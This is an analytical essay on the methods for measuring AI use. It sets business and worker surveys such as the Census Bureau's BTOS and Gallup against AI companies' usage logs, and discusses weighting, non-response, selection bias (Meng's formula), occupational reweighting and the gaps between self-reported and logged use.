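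The projection may also have been too high. European firms choose from a list of uses that includes production, marketing and accounting, so they have a reason to report each one separately. US firms that used AI in marketing had nowhere else to report it, and some probably answered "yes" to the question about goods and services. If so, the 7 percent already included some of the uses that the projection added.

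How the United States ranks against Europe depends partly on whether a questionnaire includes a list. Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States, but the 17 percent from the new question is below Eurostat's figure of about 20 percent for the EU. At 34 percent, the United States would be level with the Netherlands, one of Europe's leading adopters.

### How much weighting explains

In the 2026 supplement, 18 percent of firms used AI, but the figure rises to 32 percent when the Census Bureau weights firms by employment. The first figure is better for studying how many businesses have adopted AI, and the second for studying how many workers it might affect.

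Comparing the share of firms that use AI with a share weighted by employment can hide years of growth. In a 2018 Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms, fewer than 6 percent used any of five AI-related technologies, but the figure was just over 18 percent when weighted by employment, according to The Living Library's summary of a paper by Kristina McElheran. Someone who compared that 18 percent with the 18 percent of firms in the 2026 supplement might conclude that AI had not spread in seven years.

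Weighting accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 percent and the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent. The Atlanta Fed weights its results by employment, and about 27 percent of responses to its Survey of Business Uncertainty come from firms with at least 250 employees, compared with about 2 percent in the Census Bureau's BTOS. Allen considers these differences the most important source of variation, but weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employment raises it only to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

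One possible reason is that executives know more about what their firms do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and argue that executives are the best people to ask. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if every firm that answered "do not know" in the Census Bureau's late-2025 survey had been using AI, the share of firms using it would have been only about 29 percent.

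The two groups may also have different ideas of what counts as using AI. Allen suggests that Census Bureau respondents may think the question is about substantial use, even after the rewording. Executives seem to include light use. In the four-country survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Some executives may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI because investors and colleagues expect it.

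Even within a single survey, the results depend on how AI use is defined. In a supplement, the Census Bureau asked firms about the business's use of AI and also whether employees had used it to help with any work-related tasks, such as writing emails. On the employee question, 23 percent of firms answered "yes," or 41 percent when weighted by employment. Some of the increase over the business question may come from the longer period, since the questionnaire, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025), asks about six months of employees' use but only two weeks of the firm's.

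That 41 percent matches the share of workers who said they used generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, but the firm-based figure should be higher. A firm with 1,000 employees adds all of them to the weighted figure even if only 50 use AI. If both surveys were right, every employee of every AI-using firm would have to be a user. The Census Bureau's respondents are therefore probably still missing some of their colleagues' AI use.

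Gallup's results support this. In the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent of employees used AI in their role, but only 47 percent said their organization had integrated it, and another 20 percent didn't know whether it had. So at least 5 percent of employees used AI without saying that their organization had integrated it. Allen doubts that unapproved use is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, because so many executives report adoption. But it could matter more in the Census Bureau's survey, where far fewer firms say they use AI.

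### When most people don't answer

The Census Bureau chooses its firms at random, but answering is voluntary. About 117,000 businesses responded during the 2026 supplement, a response rate of around 10 percent. In a simple random sample of that size with no non-response, the margin of error on a figure of 18 percent would be about 0.2 points. The uncertainty caused by the missing 90 percent could be far larger:

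true share = response rate × share among those who answered + (1 − response rate) × share among those who didn't

If 14 percent of the firms that didn't answer used AI, instead of 18 percent, the true share would be 14.4 percent. If 25 percent of them did, it would be 24.3 percent. The responses alone can't rule out much more extreme values. The true share would be 1.8 percent if none of the missing firms used AI, and 91.8 percent if all of them did.

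Weighting by industry and firm size can reduce the bias from firms that don't respond, but respondents and nonrespondents of the same size and industry may still differ in how much they use AI. Some managers may be too busy for a 20-minute questionnaire because their firm is growing quickly, and growing firms may use more AI, which would push the survey's estimate down. But people who like technology may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would push the estimate up. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without other data on the firms that didn't respond.

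Britain's Labour Force Survey, the main source of the country's unemployment rate, is a well-known case of this problem. By 2023 fewer than one in five of the people selected were responding, and in October of that year the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual estimates from the survey. The Census Bureau has less at stake with the BTOS, which it labels experimental, but the response rate is even lower. A change of one or two percentage points in AI adoption therefore deserves some caution, even when the sample is very large.

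### Small groups and old answers

A survey large enough to describe a country can be much too small to describe an occupation. Gallup's February 2026 survey had 23,717 respondents. Spread evenly over the more than 900 occupations in O*NET, they would come to about 26 per occupation. If half of them used AI, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way, too wide to distinguish an occupation where a third of people used AI from one where two thirds did.

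Combining several surveys reduces the margin of error, but AI use can change while the data are being collected. Four quarters of Gallup data would provide roughly 100 people per occupation and cut the margin of error to about 10 points. However, the share of employees using AI rose from 40 to 52 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so the combined figure would average four quarters with quite different levels of use.

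A single survey round can include too few businesses to measure AI use reliably, even across an entire industry. In the BTOS, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI fell from 21.6 to 18.6 percent in early February 2026, then returned to 21.8 percent two weeks later. It is unlikely that one in seven of the businesses using AI stopped for two weeks and then started again. Kent Applied averages the results over 12 weeks, which is long enough for all six panels to respond once.

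Publication can add to the delay. The Census Bureau asked households about AI in June 2025 and published the answers about ten months later, in April 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*. Gallup's figure for work rose by 12 points in one year. Reports of survey results can also confuse households with individuals. USAFacts first reports that 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools, but the survey asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. A retired couple would count as users if their teenage grandson lived with them and used ChatGPT for homework.

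### Non-users and population totals

Despite these problems, surveys can reach people and firms that don't use AI and so don't appear in an AI company's logs. In its supplement, the Census Bureau asks firms that don't plan to use AI for their reasons, with options that include cost, privacy, a lack of skilled staff and AI not being applicable to the business. These reasons call for different policies. A training programme might help a firm whose staff lack the skills, but it would do little for one that has no use for AI.

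Surveys can also ask about changes that happen away from the chatbot. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that, in Gallup's November release, frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. These are people's own impressions, and their memories may be wrong, but a chatbot's logs don't record how long someone spent on a report before she had a chatbot.

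Non-users' answers about what they expect to do next have so far been fairly accurate. In the supplement, which covered November 2025 to January 2026, firms' answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months. The two readings for July 2026 were 21.5 and 21.8 percent.

Other data that seem to cover all businesses often cover only some of them. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, but that figure comes from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, and it covers only Ramp's customers. The Census Bureau's figure for that month was about 24 percent. Payments are good evidence that a firm bought something, and they don't depend on how a question is worded. But a firm that chooses modern expense software may well be more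 likely to buy AI too, and Ramp can't correct for that using only its own customers.

A probability sample also lets researchers estimate a total for the whole population. If 45 percent of a representative sample of workers use generative AI, then in a country with 100 million workers about 45 million do. That total counts someone who uses ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot once, whereas adding together the three companies' user counts would include her three times.

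## Whom do usage logs represent?

OpenAI has records on hundreds of millions of people, while Gallup surveys about 24,000 US employees a quarter. The larger source doesn't necessarily give a better picture of the population, because size alone can't make a company's users representative.

### Why size doesn't cure selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far a large sample can make up for a biased one. The error in any sample average is the product of three terms:

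error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the true population average. The fraction of the population in the data is f. The standard deviation, σ, describes how much people vary in the thing being measured. For a yes-or-no question, it is at most 0.5, when the population splits evenly. The correlation, ρ, is between being in the data and having the trait, measured across the whole population. It is zero if people with the trait are as likely to be in the data as people without it, and positive if they are more likely.

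Suppose a country has 250 million adults, half of whom work in offices, and an AI company tries to estimate that share from its 50 million users. The fraction observed, f, is 0.2, and σ is 0.5. Let ρ be 0.05, which most researchers would consider a very weak correlation. Here, that means 22 percent of office workers use the product, compared with 18 percent of other adults. The error is then 0.05 × √(0.8/0.2) × 0.5, or 0.05, so the company would estimate the share at 55 percent rather than the true 50 percent.

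For this question, data from the company's 50 million users give an estimate about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 100 people, which has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the users as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.014 percentage points, which is far too small.

Collecting more data helps little. If the company observed half of all adults and ρ stayed the same, its data would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Reducing ρ helps more. Meng calculates that cutting it by a fifth increases the equivalent sample size by more than half. Random selection works well because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 0.00006 in a population of 250 million.

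The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any method of data collection, as long as the recorded values are correct. Classifier errors would add further error. A company can't use the formula to measure the bias in its logs from the logs alone. They cover only users, so they contain no information about how users differ from non-users, and estimating ρ requires a trustworthy figure from another source. Meng used the official result of the 2016 US presidential election. In a large election survey, ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

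ρ also depends on the question. A chatbot's users may include about the same share of left-handed people as the general population but a very different share of people who write software. Adoption is the extreme case. Everyone in a product's logs is a user, so ρ is 1, and the logs alone would suggest an adoption rate of 100 percent even if only a fifth of adults use the product.

### How large surveys overstated vaccination

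Statisticians had an unusual chance to measure this kind of error during the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with three surveys that asked US adults whether they had received a first dose.

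| Survey | How it recruited people | Average size | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Through the news feeds of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | By text message and email | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | From a panel originally recruited by post | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its stated uncertainty was also much more realistic, since its 95 percent confidence intervals included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April 2021, the estimate from Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points in a population of about 250 million adults.

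The CDC's count also had problems, such as late reports from states, so Bradley and colleagues checked what would happen if it were off by 5 or 10 percent. An error of that size would be less than 10 percentage points, too small to explain the whole gap in either large survey.

The Delphi-Facebook survey took a random sample of active Facebook users, much as OpenAI takes a random sample of messages from its usage logs. Random sampling within a platform makes the results representative of that platform, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who joined and people who didn't.

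Weighting didn't solve the problem either. Delphi-Facebook didn't weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by education, age, sex and race, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. It could contact only the roughly 81 percent of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address. Even among people with the same education, those who answered were presumably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. An AI company that weighted its users by age and country could have the same problem.

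The U.S. Census Bureau had no stake in the answer, yet its Household Pulse survey had nearly as large an error as the survey conducted through Facebook. The Bureau's survey of businesses has a low response rate, so there is reason for caution about its results too.

Biased data can show trends and comparisons correctly only if the bias stays the same. The errors in the two large surveys were only a few percentage points in January 2021 but grew during the vaccination campaign, so both surveys exaggerated the increase in vaccination. Their rankings of states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the CDC's in March, though they were much closer by May.

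### Claude's users and the US workforce

Employment data are the best available outside check on AI usage logs. Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of US jobs, and call the ratio ψ (psi). A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal. The ratio is about 9.5 for computer and mathematical occupations on consumer Claude.

The table uses their figures for February 2026. "Enterprise" means software that connects directly to Anthropic's models. The last column comes from the Real-Time Population Survey of December 2024 and shows the share of workers who used generative AI at work.

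| Occupations | Share of US jobs | Share of consumer Claude | Share of enterprise Claude | ψ on consumer Claude | Workers using AI, by survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 47.9% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 33.5% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 18.5% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 45.2% |
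| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 11.9% |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 20.4% |

The survey's figures for food preparation and transportation are averages for broader groups, because too few people in those jobs answered.

Some of the imbalance on Claude is real, since programmers in the survey use AI at work at about four times the rate of cooks. But programmers' ratio on Claude is more than 100 times that of cooks. Programmers may also use AI much more heavily than other users, or prefer Claude to its competitors. The survey can't separate these explanations because it counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who asked a thousand.

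Nearly as many managers as programmers use AI, but management is underrepresented on Claude. Perhaps managers use whatever their employer provides, which may be Microsoft's Copilot. Many of them may also be in Claude's logs under other occupations, because Anthropic classifies the task and not the user.

These proportions change as the company changes its products. The computing share of consumer conversations rose from 28 percent in December 2024 to 36 percent in August 2025, then fell to 32 percent. Claude Code came out during the rise. Over the fourteen months to February 2026, about 42 percent of occupations moved into a different quarter of the ranking by AI use. Some may have moved because Claude was attracting different users, even if the work hadn't changed.

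### From conversation counts to job losses

This matters more because economists use the logs to study employment as well as to describe Claude. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published by Anthropic, introduces a measure called "observed exposure". The measure starts with existing ratings of whether a language model could help with each task in an occupation, then gives more weight to tasks that appear more often in Claude conversations. An occupation scores highly if AI could do much of its work and people are already asking Claude to do it.

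Their measure seemed to have an advantage over the ratings alone, because it was related to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034 and the ratings weren't. Projected growth was 0.70 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

Yin and Ogut tested how much results like this depend on who uses the platform. They used census records for 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million observations of workers, to compare how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They then repeated the calculation, changing only the source of the exposure data. With consumer Claude's conversation shares from December 2024, a one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the shares from February 2026, the fall was 0.22 points.

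Yin and Ogut also report that the result changes sign between Anthropic's consumer and enterprise data when they put each set of conversations into Massenkoff and McCrory's formula. In the latest data, the consumer version gives a fall of 0.076 points and the enterprise version a rise of 0.055. The sign change is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the enterprise estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates therefore aren't evidence that AI use by businesses creates jobs. When Yin and Ogut use the conversation shares without the formula, both sources show a fall.

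Anthropic classifies both sets of conversations in the same way, so Yin and Ogut attribute the disagreement to differences in the occupations of the people using each product. But their comparison can't rule out that people in the same occupation also use the two products for different things. For example, an accountant might ask the chatbot about a tax rule, while her employer's software sends Claude thousands of invoices.

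### What reweighting removes

To correct for the mix of occupations, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's exposure score by ψ, so that its weight matches its share of the workforce. For Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, the estimated fall in employment shrinks by 93 percent, from 0.139 to 0.010 percentage points, and is then indistinguishable from zero. For Microsoft Copilot, the estimate shrinks by 42 percent, from 0.191 to 0.110, and remains statistically significant. The relationship with projected job growth shrinks by 45 percent, from 0.70 to 0.38 points.

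Yin and Ogut explain the smaller correction for Copilot by saying that its users resemble the US workforce more closely. The evidence for this is rather weak. Their Copilot data consist of a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation, not counts of users or conversations. They infer the resemblance from a correlation of 0.33 between that score and employment.

I would also be careful with the 93 percent.

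Dividing by ψ removes every difference between the platform and the workforce, including real ones, such as programmers using AI more than cooks do. Yin and Ogut can defend this because they define exposure as what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. But the division removes information that would be useful to someone who wants to know where AI is already changing work.

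The correction also gives large occupations more weight. Before it, the most exposed occupations are statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards they are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The large number of cashiers doesn't make any one cashier's job more exposed. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that reweighting simple conversation shares in this way would just produce each occupation's share of employment, with no information about AI.

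A government would spend money very differently depending on which of the two rankings it chose. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund. With the platform's weights, $3.87 billion went to occupations with above-median wages in which more than 60 percent of workers had degrees. With the workforce's weights, that money shifted towards middle-wage occupations.

### The assumption behind the bounds

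Yin and Ogut treat the reweighted figure as one end of a range, with the original estimate at the other. For employment after 2022, the range is a fall of 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. For projected growth over the decade, it is 0.38 to 0.70 points.

The true value lies within these ranges only if selection within occupations biases the result in the same direction as selection between them. Suppose the accountants who use Claude ask mostly about tasks that AI does well, such as drafting letters, and rarely about tasks it does badly. Accounting would then look more exposed than it is, and the surplus of programmers among Claude users would also raise the overall estimate. This pattern of use among accountants is plausible if early users look for the easiest gains. But if accountants use older software for the easy tasks and save the difficult ones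 for Claude, the true value could fall outside these ranges.

Yin and Ogut say that nobody can check this assumption yet, for want of representative data on how workers divide their time between tasks.

Replacing the logs with a survey doesn't settle whether exposure goes with higher or lower projected growth either, because the direction depends on how researchers measure exposure. When Yin and Ogut measured it by the share of workers who reported using AI at work, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with projected growth 1.67 points higher. With Copilot's scores, projected growth was 1.50 points lower, and with ChatGPT's figures it was 1.74 points higher. The ChatGPT result is the least reliable, because OpenAI's figures covered only five broad groups of occupations and every job in a group received the same value.

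### Different companies, different users

The companies' users differ widely, for example in how much of their use is for coding. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that coding made up 4.6 percent of ChatGPT requests in OpenAI's Signals data. The computing share on consumer Claude is about seven times as high.

The two categories differ because Anthropic's also includes mathematical work and other computing tasks. Anthropic's figure is also a share of only the conversations that match some occupation's tasks, but even if half of all Claude conversations matched none, computing would still make up 16 percent of the total. Counting messages instead of conversations should also raise ChatGPT's figure, since programming chats tend to be long. However, Signals leaves out Codex, so some of ChatGPT's programmers may have dropped out of the series.

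The companies also sort conversations differently. Cai and colleagues note that Microsoft and OpenAI matched conversations to broader activities than Anthropic did. These choices could explain some of the gap between any two companies' figures, but probably not a sevenfold gap in something as easy to recognize as code.

Even a low percentage of ChatGPT messages can amount to a lot of coding. At 2.6 billion messages a day, 4.6 percent would be about 120 million coding messages. Estimating how much coding people do with AI therefore requires each company's total as well as its percentages.

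Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, which excluded minors, according to Harvard University (2025). Findings about the typical message therefore largely reflect how young adults use ChatGPT.

Google's users may differ from those of other AI companies. Its first ATLAS report, published in July 2026, used 15 million conversations from products including the Gemini app and AI Mode in Google's search engine (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). People can come across AI Mode while searching for something else, so the data probably include many people who would never have opened a chatbot. This could make the users in the data more typical of the public, but the data also mix deliberate use of AI with something closer to ordinary search.

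### The AI Observatory and other independent collections

Researchers outside the companies have started to assemble their own collections of conversations. The AI Observatory, released in August 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, combines seven existing datasets. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it contains 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

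In one test, the Observatory's researchers took the filter that Anthropic used to select work-related conversations and applied it to other datasets. It removed 48 percent of the material, so the filtered results left out nearly half of what these people did with AI.

Anthropic was studying economic tasks, so it had good reason to filter out other conversations. The filter was also fairly loose. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 percent of the conversations that passed it weren't for work. The researchers kept these because they were interested in any task people do with AI, paid or unpaid. Planning a family budget, for example, can resemble an accountant's work. The results therefore describe neither all use of Claude nor use at work alone.

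We can't infer from the 48 percent how much of Claude's own traffic the filter removes, because the Observatory's conversations are a convenience sample. They come from people who agreed to share their chats with researchers and who may be more interested in technology or have less to hide. The collection is also too small to support many conclusions about most individual models, since its 5,000 users are spread over 52 models and three years. It is more useful for testing the companies' methods than for estimating how the public uses AI.

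Other collections have the same weakness. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat and classified 61.1 percent of them as work, compared with 37.3 percent in OpenAI's global Signals data. Australians may use ChatGPT for work more than other people do, but WildChat's volunteers may also be unusual. The datasets differ in both country and source, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

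The largest of these projects is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, 3.4 million in all. It is independent of OpenAI and much larger than the Observatory, but its panel is also opt-in. If half of American adults had some trait and were 1.8 times as likely as the other half to join, about 64 percent of the panel would have that trait. That corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.005 in Meng's formula.

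The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, studies chatbot use through web traffic rather than volunteers' chats. Its *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses data from the analytics company Similarweb to compare use across countries and demographic groups. Traffic data can cover several companies' chatbots at once, but it doesn't show what visitors asked.

### The companies' reply

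The companies can fairly say that they describe their own users and don't claim to measure the workforce. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents the 2025 study as one of consumer use, and OpenAI describes Signals as "built to complement official statistics and academic research". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify its users' jobs.

For *Working with AI*, Microsoft's researchers collected 100,000 conversations at random from the company's logs and another 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They based most of the analysis on the random set because people who rate answers may not be typical users. They reasonably describe that set as representative of what users do with one free chatbot.

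David Deming writes in *I read the AI usage reports* that the research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agrees far more than it differs. He discloses that he helped write OpenAI's study and says that no AI lab has ever paid him. Agreement between companies with such different users makes it less likely that a pattern is specific to one product. But a bias that all three share would not show up as a disagreement, and none of them observes people who don't use AI. Yin and Ogut show mathematically that averaging several platforms can reduce selection bias when their biases differ. If every platform has too many programmers and too few cooks, the average will still have too many programmers and too few cooks.

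Stating a limitation also doesn't stop people from ignoring it. The Delphi-Facebook team warned readers to be cautious about its estimates of vaccination levels, then reported such estimates in its own publications. Similarly, Anthropic published Massenkoff and McCrory's study, which uses conversations on Claude to help explain job growth across the US economy.

Yin and Ogut think researchers can keep using the logs, but recommend that anyone who uses them to study employment also report results reweighted to match the workforce and repeat the analysis with another company's data. Reweighting takes little extra work when a company publishes its conversation data by detailed occupation, as Anthropic does, because the employment figures are already public.

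## Do logs and self-reports agree about the same people?

Even if a company's users matched the workforce, its logs might still differ from what those users report about themselves. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers compared logs with self-reports for phones and social media and found that people are poor judges of their own use.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies of digital media use, with a total sample of about 52,000. The correlation between self-reported and logged use was 0.38, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.42. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.38 means that about 62 percent of the people who report above-average use are also above average in the logs, compared with 50 percent if the two measures were unrelated.

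The average self-report was usually wrong too, falling within 5 percent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so analysts can't correct a survey by scaling every answer down.

Errors like these can hide real relationships. Suppose the true correlation between AI use and pay were 0.30. If reported use had a correlation of 0.38 with actual use, and the reporting errors were random, a survey would show a correlation of only about 0.11 between reported use and pay.

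Self-report errors that aren't random can create false correlations. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the self-reports of 495 adolescents with tracking software on their phones. Their past-year reports of social media use were correlated with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but their tracked use wasn't. Unhappy teenagers may remember more screen time than they had, though the difference could also arise because the tracking covered a shorter period. Past-year reports averaged 1.44 hours a day, compared with 1.64 tracked, while reports made just after the tracking averaged 1.63, so memory seems to matter.

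The log can also be the source that is wrong. The gap between the two has two parts:

reported use − logged use = (reported use − true use) + (true use − logged use)

Part of the gap between a self-report and a log is the person's error, and the rest is use that the log missed. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study in which 49 students reported 145 minutes a day on Facebook and software recorded 26. The software ran only on their computers, so if they spent another 60 minutes a day on Facebook on their phones, about half of the 119-minute gap would be use that the software missed.

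Both problems apply to AI. Someone who uses Copilot at the office and Claude at home will look like a light user in either company's records. Some survey questions are also very hard to answer from memory. For its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked its staff what percentage of their work had involved AI tools 12 months earlier.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

The largest study to link AI users' answers to their logs is the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026. Anthropic matched about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five.

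Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were systematically higher than observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that Anthropic already sees people doing with Claude. Anthropic concluded that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for".

That doesn't follow from these figures. An accountant might think that AI could do 60 percent of her work but use it for only 10 percent. Her answer and her logs would then both be right. The comparison also sets one person's job against a whole occupation. If she only prepares tax returns, AI might be able to do most of her work but only a small part of what accountants do in general. Anthropic mentions this second problem and adds that its survey reached heavier users. Respondents' answers fell between the logged figures and theoretical exposure, the share of tasks that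 a language model could in principle do. That isn't surprising, since the question was about what AI could do.

Anthropic could run a better test with the data it already has by asking people which tasks they gave Claude in the past two weeks and comparing each answer with that person's own sessions.

The linked survey is more useful for showing the errors in inferring people's jobs from logs. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for tasks other than management. The survey is surely the better source on people's jobs, since most people can report their own job correctly.

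Logs can also be imprecise about individuals. If half of someone's sessions involve handing Claude a whole task, a random sample of 20 sessions would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and a sample of five would have a margin of about 44 points. This noise would weaken the correlation between survey answers and logs even if everyone's answers were perfectly accurate.

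Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but those who completed the survey may differ from those who didn't. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, similar to the share in Claude's logs, and only 12 percent were women. The automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If that difference held for all users, a sample that was half women would have an automated share about 2.8 points lower. This correction is fairly small, but it assumes that the women who answered resemble those who didn't.

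### Collaboration or delegation?

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a different kind of gap between self-reports and logs. Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals, recruited through crowdwork platforms, for 10 to 15 minutes each. In the survey data, 65 percent described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (working with it) and 35 percent as automation (having it do tasks for them). In Anthropic's logs, 47 percent of tasks involved augmentation and 49 percent automation.

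The self-reports and the logs come from different people, and many of those who described their own use may have mainly used other companies' chatbots. The self-reports also count people, while the logs count conversations. Suppose 65 people each had five collaborative conversations and 35 people each had ten conversations in which they handed over a task. Then 65 percent of people would be collaborators, but only 48 percent of conversations would be collaborative. This difference in counting could explain the whole gap even if everyone answered accurately.

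Definitions may also matter. Anthropic's classifier counts a conversation as automation if the user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, but the user may well think of that as working together. The user may also rewrite the email after the chat ends, which Anthropic wouldn't know.

But the self-reports may be inaccurate. In the interviews, 69 percent of the general sample mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work, and one fact-checker kept quiet about using it after a colleague said they hated AI. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. People who feel that stigma or want that control may prefer to describe themselves as collaborating with AI. The study can't show how much this affected the 65 percent figure.

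In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) designed survey questions to match what he could measure in chat histories that users exported and donated. He compared answers from 24 survey respondents with 24 sets of logs but, to protect privacy, didn't link anyone's answers to their own history.

The two groups were similar in minutes per session and activity on a typical day, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week. The largest differences were in how people used ChatGPT. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey group, while one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the logs. The median number of kinds of task was four in the logs and two in the survey.

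The logs are probably right about prompt length, since they contain the prompts themselves and people remember a long, careful request more easily than "make it shorter". The agreement on the amount of use is weaker evidence. With 24 people in each group, the difference between two percentages can have a margin of error of nearly 30 points, so only very large gaps would be detectable. Two groups can also have the same average even if every person misjudges their own use.

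### Why scientists seem to ignore AI for ideas

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 and a survey of 528 scientists. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the scientists ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, but it accounted for only 4.2 percent of Claude sessions. Data gathering, which they ranked second, made up 11.5 percent of sessions, while data analysis made up 33.7 percent.

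An activity can be important without taking much time. Anthropic estimates that scientists spend 7.1 percent of their research time on ideas and 28.6 percent on gathering data. Ideas' share of Claude sessions is about 60 percent of their share of research time, while for data gathering the figure is only 40 percent. Anthropic notes that collecting data often involves physical work, and that some scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves.

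The time estimates come from SciNet, a dataset of research tasks that its creators built with a language model, not from the scientists in the survey (Park, 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the study). The classifier chose the correct task for 69 percent of 5,000 artificial transcripts. Its errors don't seem to explain the overall pattern, because the main correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when Anthropic kept only the sessions with the most confident labels.

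A more serious problem is that each session gets a single task label. If a biologist thinks of a new hypothesis while Claude is helping her with a regression, the session will probably count as data analysis. The survey also reached mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, while computer science was the largest field in the Claude sessions.

Using AI to develop research ideas looks much more common if you count people instead of sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the study that 68 percent had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 4.2 percent of sessions. If each session had a 4.2 percent chance of being about ideas, about 69 percent of scientists would have at least one such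 session after 27 sessions.

Neither company's logs include the specialized models that scientists use for tasks such as predicting protein structures. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science*, a Google study, that the scientists they surveyed used such models about as much as coding assistants. A survey therefore covers the range of AI that scientists use more completely than any chatbot's logs.

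### Faster or slower?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a trial in 2025 that compared how much developers thought AI sped them up with its measured effect on the same developers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, and believed afterwards that it had reduced it by 20 percent. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19 percent longer.

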